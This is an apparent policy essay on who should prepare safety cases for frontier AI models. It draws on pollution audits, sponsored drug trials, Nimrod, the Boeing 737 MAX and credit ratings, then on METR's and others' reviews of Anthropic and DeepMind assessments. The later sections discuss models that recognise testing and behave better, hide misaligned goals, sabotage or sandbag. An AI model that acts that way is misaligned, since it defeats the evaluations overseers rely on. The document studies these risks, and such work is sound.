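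The best argument for letting companies write the standards is that nobody else knows enough to write better ones. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the right standards, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher largely accepts that policymakers should not write the technical details, but there are also technologists outside the companies. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules, rather than the companies that must follow them. Karnofsky conceded in his post that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

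The complaint about standards is therefore sound, but it supports having someone other than the developer decide how safe a release must be, and the developer could still prepare its own safety cases.

### Review or replacement

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would need another step. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* bases its argument on the fact that companies cannot audit their own accounts and drug makers cannot approve their own drugs. But companies do prepare their own accounts, and drug makers do prepare the applications for their own drugs, which outsiders then audit or decide on. These comparisons support independent review and independent decisions, but they give little reason to object to developers preparing their own safety cases.

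Critics who want an outside preparer have to show that review cannot correct the developer's bias. Whether it can depends almost entirely on the reviewers' access. The case for an outside preparer is strong if reviewers get only a polished document. But reviewers who can read the transcripts, question the testers and rerun the most important tests can correct much of the bias without preparing the safety case themselves.

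### Knowledge, action and responsibility

There are also positive reasons to leave the work with the developer, beginning with its knowledge of the system. In a 2011 lecture, *Safety Cases*, Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, lists among the motives for safety cases a "knowledge imbalance", meaning that developers know more about their products than regulators do. An AI developer knows what went into the training data, which safeguards failed in early versions and what its engineers changed last week. An outsider has to know to ask about each of these.

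Even outsiders who work inside the company might not learn everything its staff know. Greenblatt's ideal is for an embedded team with no conflicts of interest and the same access as a full employee to write the report on a company's risks. But he admits that staff might tell such a team less. They would have a reason to keep worrying information to themselves if they expected it to end up in a report that made the company look bad, and the company's own discussions might suffer.

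The developer also has to act on what it finds. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as an argument that should continue from development until after deployment. An engineer who notices a gap in the argument partway through can change the training or add a safeguard, whereas an outsider can only report it. Leveson also insists that safety has to go into a system from the beginning and "cannot be argued in after the fact". A consultant who arrived two weeks before launch could do little to change a finished design.

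The other reason for developers to prepare their own safety cases is responsibility. If an outside body wrote the case and the model then caused a disaster, the developer could say that it had relied on the experts, an excuse it wouldn't have if it had signed the case itself. Kelly (2003) described Europe's move from design rules to safety cases as a shift of responsibility back onto developers and operators. Even Leveson, who dislikes safety cases, considers it much more effective to give companies the primary responsibility for safety, with regulators overseeing them, because companies directly control what happens. She adds that in some industries companies are unable or unwilling to take this responsibility, and regulators must then take more control.

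These reasons support having the developer write the safety argument more strongly than they support having it run the capability tests. Only the developer can explain why it chose its safeguards and how they fit together, and it should be accountable for the claim that they are good enough. It can make that claim without having run every test itself. A builder can take responsibility for a bridge even if an outside laboratory tested the concrete, and can order stronger concrete if the sample fails.

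A developer's knowledge of its model does help with testing. The developer can remove safeguards, train a special version of the model for the task and give it the tools it works best with. Outsiders without this help may get worse results and underestimate the model. But a lack of effort is also hardest to see in testing. Any competent reader can challenge a weak written argument, while a half-hearted attempt to elicit a capability produces a low score that looks just like real inability, and the developer would prefer a low score.

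It would make sense for the developer to write the safety argument and for an outside party to run, or at least repeat, the tests it most depends on. The developer would still run its own tests throughout development, since it needs them to decide what to do next. It would also have to share its tools and its knowledge of the model with the outside party, or that party's results would be less useful than its own.

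### How arguing for safety affects the writer

Leveson's main objection to safety cases would apply even if the writer had nothing to gain. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for an argument that a system is safe. She told the oil industry inquiry that someone who sets out to write that argument will look for evidence that supports it and usually not for evidence against it. In the worst case, employees spend their time proving that a system is safe when they should be making it safe. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft blamed safety cases for creating such a "culture of paper safety".

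Other safety engineers accept only part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, argued on a mailing list for safety engineers that people were stretching the term "confirmation bias" far beyond its original meaning. Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that Ladkin had made up a narrow definition. They disagreed largely about terminology, since Ladkin accepted that people may approve a safety case because it is long and honest people worked hard on it, and he was willing to call that a bias.

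White (2014), who had written several safety cases, granted in the same discussion that a writer sets out to argue that the system is safe, but said that "you can only make a claim that the evidence supports". Something like this happened when Anthropic wrote its first safety case about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Sam Bowman, who worked on it, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had planned to make three largely independent arguments, one of them based on the model's limited capabilities, but dropped the plan and argued differently. White could point to this as proof that evidence limits what a writer can argue. Leveson could reply that the argument changed but the conclusion, that the risk was very low, did not. If the model really was safe, both would be right, and readers could not use the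 finished document to distinguish between their accounts.

Greenblatt makes a similar objection to safety cases for AI. He expects that writing one would put researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He thinks the effect would be worse at an AI company, because the company would very likely go ahead even without a good case, and would press its researchers to make the case look as good as possible. He would prefer a risk report, which collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and staff interviews. Such a report need not reach a verdict on how large the risk is.

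Greenblatt's proposal would change the document's name and also list what it must contain, so writers would have to examine issues that an argument for safety could skip. One reader of the Redwood Research blog doubted that the name would make much difference to what people put in the document, which would be a fair criticism if only the name changed. Greenblatt accepts that companies could still press the writers to play down their concerns.

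Greenblatt himself raises a more serious difficulty, the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk will probably be thin, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. Missing evidence counts against release if a developer must show that its model is safe, but may count in favour if others must find evidence of danger in a risk report. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he doubts that a poor safety case would persuade anyone to stop a developer, and he expects the demand for safety cases to produce mostly bad ones. He proposes that the developer write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others would criticise it. That keeps the burden on the developer, but it also makes the report more dependent on someone outside the company who is willing to search for unfavourable evidence.

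A stricter version would require the writer to make a full case that the system is dangerous, as strongly as the evidence allows. For the invented release, the writer might point out that the model got most of the way through the attack in three of its 10 attempts, that a customer could supply better tools, and that 10 failures do not rule out a success rate of one in ten. The opposing case would help the reader as well as the writer. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, summarised one of Leveson's worries as the danger that a regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, in a discussion that Ladkin continued in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). A regulator who had two opposed cases to read would find it harder to adopt that mindset.

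The usefulness of the second case would depend largely on who wrote it. If the same people wrote both cases, they would be tempted to raise only the objections they had already answered. A separate team of employees would try harder, but could damage their careers by finding serious weaknesses. Outsiders would have neither problem, though they would need access to the same records as the developer to find the real weaknesses. They might also exaggerate the dangers, because critics hired to find them would have little to show for their work if there were none.

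## Evidence from other industries on self-assessment and paid assessors

Researchers have measured how far money can distort an assessment, though not yet in AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a two-year randomised experiment on auditors who check factories for pollution in Gujarat, India.

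### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to file a yearly pollution audit with the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false figures could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers before the experiment began that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

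The experiment covered 473 factories. A random half moved to a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

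Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

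The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits gave factories a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them, and it acted mainly on extreme violations. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more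 than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the first three changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But every factory in the new system moved to the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that month could have caused the jump. The evidence on re-checks is weaker still: auditors became more accurate at old-system factories after a surprise visit from the colleges. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a flat fee would not stop them from looking for a lenient one, and an auditor who received more money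 but faced no re-checks could keep it without auditing more accurately.

The results rule out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one.

Being third parties was not enough to make the auditors in Gujarat truthful. They became more truthful when the factory could no longer choose or pay them and someone else repeated their work. For AI, this suggests that hiring an outside assessor achieves little if the developer can replace the assessor and nobody re-checks the results. The fee and the time allowed also matter, since an AI assessor given a few days for a month's work is in much the same position as an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of the readings.

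### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

The closest parallel to a developer testing its own model is a drug company testing its own drug. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

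| Finding | How often in sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results show that the product works | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

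A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. The four papers on harms are too few to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias. That is too strong, because nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random. A company pays for large trials mostly when a drug has done well in small ones, so its drugs may succeed more often even if it runs every trial honestly. Companies can also afford bigger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. Independent researchers may also choose to study drugs they have doubts about.

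These explanations could account for better results, but they do not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. If a drug is good, both the results and the conclusions should be favourable. This finding comes from only six papers, but it is the best evidence in the review that sponsorship affects judgement as well as the choice of what to study.

The usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. According to the University of Sydney, sponsors can influence an outcome in ways including how they frame the question and design the study. A company makes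 those choices before it collects any data, just as an AI developer chooses which threats to test before it runs the model. In either case, a reviewer who checked only whether the tests followed good procedure could miss the most important bias.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared the Nimrod's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

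Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that preparing it with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the accident.

The safety case took four years to write, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, so lack of time does not seem to explain its failure. The review largely blamed an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* explains that those involved therefore treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They searched for old design documents when they should have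 been analysing the aircraft afresh. The ministry then accepted the result with little challenge, having "outsourced its thinking", as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts it.

The Nimrod was already in service, so nobody needed the safety case to start selling it. The failure therefore supports Leveson's worry that people who expect a system to be safe will write a document concluding that it is, even without the pressure of a launch. It also shows the risk of giving the work to outsiders. The ministry's air force flew the aircraft, but the ministry relied on a contractor to identify how it might catch fire. Adding an independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not solve the problem, and the review held it partly responsible.

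According to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up the Authority in April 2010 as a new regulator for military flying. One of the four recommendations it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases". Greenblatt's proposal for risk reports on AI has a similar purpose.

### Boeing's delegated certification

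The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe, but lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. According to AirInsight, these "authorized representatives" at Boeing have special permission to judge whether designs meet the FAA's requirements. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the regulator.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 under this arrangement. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's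 *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing prepared the safety assessments of MCAS, and the FAA was supposed to oversee them. An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand the assessments until after the first crash. An international panel of regulators raised a related concern in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). MCAS had started out fairly harmless and become much more aggressive during development, and the panel asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences of that change.

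The panel also cited "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, AIN (2019) reported. The watchdog concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure these employees' independence. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House report, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including the danger of MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing failed to resolve the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

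Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The rules let Boeing treat the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967 and reassess only the parts it had changed and those the changes affected. The international panel found that this worked for separate changes but did not properly cover their combined effects. It warned that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety" when systems become complex. An AI developer that follows its own safety framework could run into the same problem with a model that nobody foresaw when the framework was written.

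It is less clear how much delegation itself was to blame. In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and of coming under the influence of the company it regulated. The international panel expressly took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general. Some of its members wanted the FAA to consider making the process less bureaucratic, so that rules meant to keep people apart would not stop them from sharing information.

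More recent evidence suggests that a manufacturer can check some things reliably. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the regulator taking alternate weeks. The quality findings over the following months were comparable whoever issued the certificates, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) gave the job back to Boeing for both models. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and still inspecting its factories, so the test was not blind. Certifying a finished aircraft is also much easier than judging MCAS, because the certifier can compare the aircraft with an approved design and doesn't have to work out how a new design might fail.

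### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how risky these securities were. The issuing bank supplied much of the information about a security, and the agency reviewed it and gave a rating. Investors then decided whether to buy, often under regulations that relied on ratings. Agencies gave their top ratings to many securities based on risky American mortgages, then had to downgrade many of them when borrowers stopped paying.

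The bank could switch rating agencies, just as a factory in Gujarat could switch auditors. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside a single agency. The team that monitored securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency paid by investors and an agency paid by the companies themselves. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

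Neither study was a randomised experiment, but each rules out one obvious alternative explanation. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at the same agency, so the difference between them did not come from one firm being more competent than another. In the other study, both agencies rated the same companies, which means the difference did not come from one agency having safer clients. Griffin and Tang's result also gives some support to separating an AI developer's assessors from its commercial staff, even if the developer pays both.

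The credit rating agencies had a conflict of interest because issuers paid them, but they also underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. An AI assessor with no financial ties to the developer can be just as wrong about what a model can do as one the developer pays.

In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for ratings upfront. An issuer could no longer avoid the fee by rejecting a rating it disliked, but it could still choose which agency to hire next time. Apollo Research refuses any job in which payment depends on the result, which similarly protects its fee but not its chance of being hired again. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

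### Operators that must write their own safety cases

In Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries, the company that runs a plant or platform has to prepare its own safety case, and a regulator with legal powers then assesses it. The regulator's role distinguishes this arrangement from the self-assessment that critics of AI developers object to. An offshore operator cannot run an installation until the regulator accepts its case. A nuclear operator needs a licence that obliges it to produce safety cases, and the regulator can withhold permission for important steps.

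The offshore system grew out of the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case. He wanted companies to do the analysis mainly to satisfy themselves, and only then the regulator, that their operations were safe. Under detailed rules, a manager could treat a passed inspection as proof of safety. If the company's own engineers have to explain what would happen if a gas pipe burst, the manager is more likely to discover gaps in their knowledge.

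The arrangement also leaves responsibility with the operator, and the regulator can criticise the safety case more freely than if it had written the case itself.

British operators pay for much of the regulators' work through charges, so the assessed company's money does not always corrupt the assessor. Unlike companies in Gujarat, these operators can't take their business to a more lenient assessor. The Nimrod aircraft, which also had a British safety case, shows how much the assessor's independence matters. The Ministry of Defence was the customer, part of the team that wrote the case, and the body that accepted it.

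The evidence that the British model prevents accidents is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The North Sea has not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but companies also changed their equipment and working practices after that disaster. Nobody has randomly assigned platforms to operate with or without safety cases. The reasons for making operators write the case are good, but they rest mostly on argument and experience.

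### What has to hold for AI

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same chimney with similar equipment and compare the result with a legal limit that the auditor had not set. A second tester can do much the same with an AI model if the developer provides the same version, tools and number of attempts. But a difference between the testers' scores is harder to interpret, because a skilled tester may get a higher score than an honest but less skilled one. Copying Gujarat's bonus for matching the re-check could do harm, because two assessors who both put in little effort would agree that the model is weak and both be paid well. A bonus for AI assessors would have to reward finding abilities that other testers had missed.

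The government set the pollution limits in Gujarat, while AI developers still largely set their own thresholds. Random assignment and re-checks could make an assessor report honestly on whether a model crosses a threshold, but they would not ensure that the threshold is set at the right level.

The experiment also had more data than an AI regulator probably would. It compared audits with re-checks using 1,118 pairs of readings, and 42 audit firms were working in the first year. If six AI developers each released four models a year, re-checking 20% of the assessments would mean repeating about five. Each assessment contains many separate tests, which would help, but a regulator might still need years to tell a lenient assessor from an unlucky one. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so random assignment would often mean choosing among two or three. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer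 assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's books. That seems to apply to frontier AI developers, but a long assignment also gives an assessor more time to become friendly with the people it is assessing.

Measurable outcomes are the hardest condition to meet. The regulator in Gujarat could go back and measure pollution, and bad credit ratings became obvious within a few years, when the securities failed. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a careless assessor who calls it safe will almost always appear to have been right. Assessors can build a record on smaller failures, such as safeguards that users break soon after release, but that record would be weaker evidence of how well they judge rarer and more serious dangers.

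Comparisons of company and independent studies could become more useful in AI than they are in medicine, where they are uncertain because drug companies choose which drugs to sponsor. Researchers could avoid this problem if a developer and an outside group tested the same models for the same abilities. They would need many such pairs of tests, and both sides would have to publish results they disliked. Even without these pairs, readers can use the finding about conclusions if the developer publishes its detailed results, by checking whether a reassuring summary follows from them.

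Boeing's experience suggests dividing the work by how settled the standard is. A developer could probably confirm that a released model has the approved safeguards switched on, as Boeing confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design, with a regulator making spot checks. A new model is more like MCAS, in that its abilities may change during development and an assessment of an early version may not hold for the released version. Delegating that assessment would be safe only if the reviewer learned of every important change and understood what it meant.

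The British model works only if the regulator has the power to reject a safety case and enough expertise to know when it should. A government could grant that power by passing a law, but expertise is harder to supply for AI. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how pumps and valves fail, while nobody yet has an agreed way to show that a dangerously capable AI model is safe. A regulator could require AI developers to write safety cases now, but for the most capable models it might have to reject every one or accept arguments it couldn't reliably judge.

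## What outside reviews of developers' assessments have found

Outside reviewers have already tried to judge developers' arguments about their most capable models, but they had no power to reject those arguments. The developer prepares the assessment, and the reviewer then checks the reasoning, repeats some of the tests or studies the same question with other methods. The best-documented reviews come largely from METR and mostly concern Anthropic, so they are weaker evidence about other reviewers and other companies.

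### Three functions of third-party assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI, describes three functions that an outside assessor can serve.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. An outsider can rerun the developer's tests, check whether they measure what the developer thinks they do, or trace the whole argument from results to conclusion. *Robustness* means examining a safety claim by methods other than the developer's, including deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. *Supplementation* means providing skills or staff the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the company to use. Because this helps prepare the assessment, only confirmation and robustness count as review.

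Each way of confirming a result can miss something. To rerun a test properly, an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact instructions, and the scores will still vary because models do not behave the same way every time. Someone who only reads the test's design cannot catch mistakes that appear when it runs, and someone who traces the argument has to rely on documents that describe how the safeguards should work. The Forum also holds that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, which suits its members because they would have to provide it.

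Asking outsiders to confirm an assessment can still change the developer's work. Before OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions of them for harmful uses to see how dangerous they could become. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked assessors to review the method instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed the training process in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

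### Agreement with Anthropic on different evidence

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, as a pilot. It agreed that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low, and judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. During the review, METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents several times (METR, 2025).

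The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible," though it had two major objections to the argument.

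METR was concerned that the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Its other concern was that Anthropic had very little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment. That claim matters because failing to find hidden goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

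The private answers sometimes reduced METR's concerns and sometimes added to them. Anthropic disclosed that one experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

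METR found the clearest mistake, which was in a survey of Anthropic employees. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

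Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic had already disclosed the five higher answers in the model's system card, but METR learned about the missing answer only through private correspondence, so a reader of the published documents could not have found the mistake.

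METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes other weaknesses in the survey. Questioning only the employees who gave worrying answers could bias the results, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. The crucial question also appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

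METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. These are good reasons to believe the model was safe in this respect, but they do little to justify the release itself, because Anthropic could not have known at the time how months of public use would turn out.

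METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result in its public report. METR published two versions of its review, one assessing the report as it stood and one allowing for the expected corrections, and advised readers to use the first. Otherwise, a developer could quietly fix its mistakes and appear never to have made them. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

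### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR also objected that Anthropic had argued in the February report only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR said AI could speed up research dramatically, and dangerously, while people still chose the direction of the research.

By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D". The new threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* By the time its models reach that point, Anthropic plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe they had reached it.

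In an 11-week review of Anthropic, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and data on how the company trains its AI, and it interviewed researchers. Its best estimate was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

The evidence for this estimate varies in strength. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In interviews and informal polls, the kind of evidence METR had warned about in May, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

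In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they [Anthropic] had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. thezvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

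METR had good grounds to say that Anthropic might have been wrong, but the published figures do not show that it was. A company that had doubled its pace by October might not have done so by July. If AI accounted for 80% of a doubling, AI alone had a little less than doubled the pace, and the range around the estimate is wide.

Anthropic did not dispute the main findings. According to ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under its safety policy.

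The August report's misalignment section received a much lighter review. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

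### Google DeepMind's safety case, reviewed from a distance

Reviewers who had very little contact with the developer found more gaps, but could not always tell what the gaps meant. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six specialists in safety and AI examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper near the end.

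DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then cited tests suggesting that Gemini did not have both.

The reviewers disputed the first part of DeepMind's argument, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They gave two examples of serious damage that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

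The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own minimum, $1 billion for financial losses. CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss was below the minimum. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could answer that its argument concerned deliberate sabotage. Still, the CrowdStrike case suggests that a model able to get one bad change accepted in the right place might not need to hide for long.

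On the second part, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's particular tests of stealth and awareness, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed.

Many of the other objections were about missing information. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They found no full analysis of how harm might occur and did not know whether DeepMind had an unpublished one, so they spent part of their time building their own. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

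Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were unsure whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its reasoning and possible flaws, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. They recommended that organisations write their own safety cases and take responsibility for them.

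### Four companies and one difficult model

In two other projects, METR collected its own evidence about models instead of reviewing a developer's written argument. It produced its *Frontier Risk Report* in February and March 2026 and published it in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the work gave it access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* adds that METR could read the models' written reasoning and that it prepared a private report for each company.

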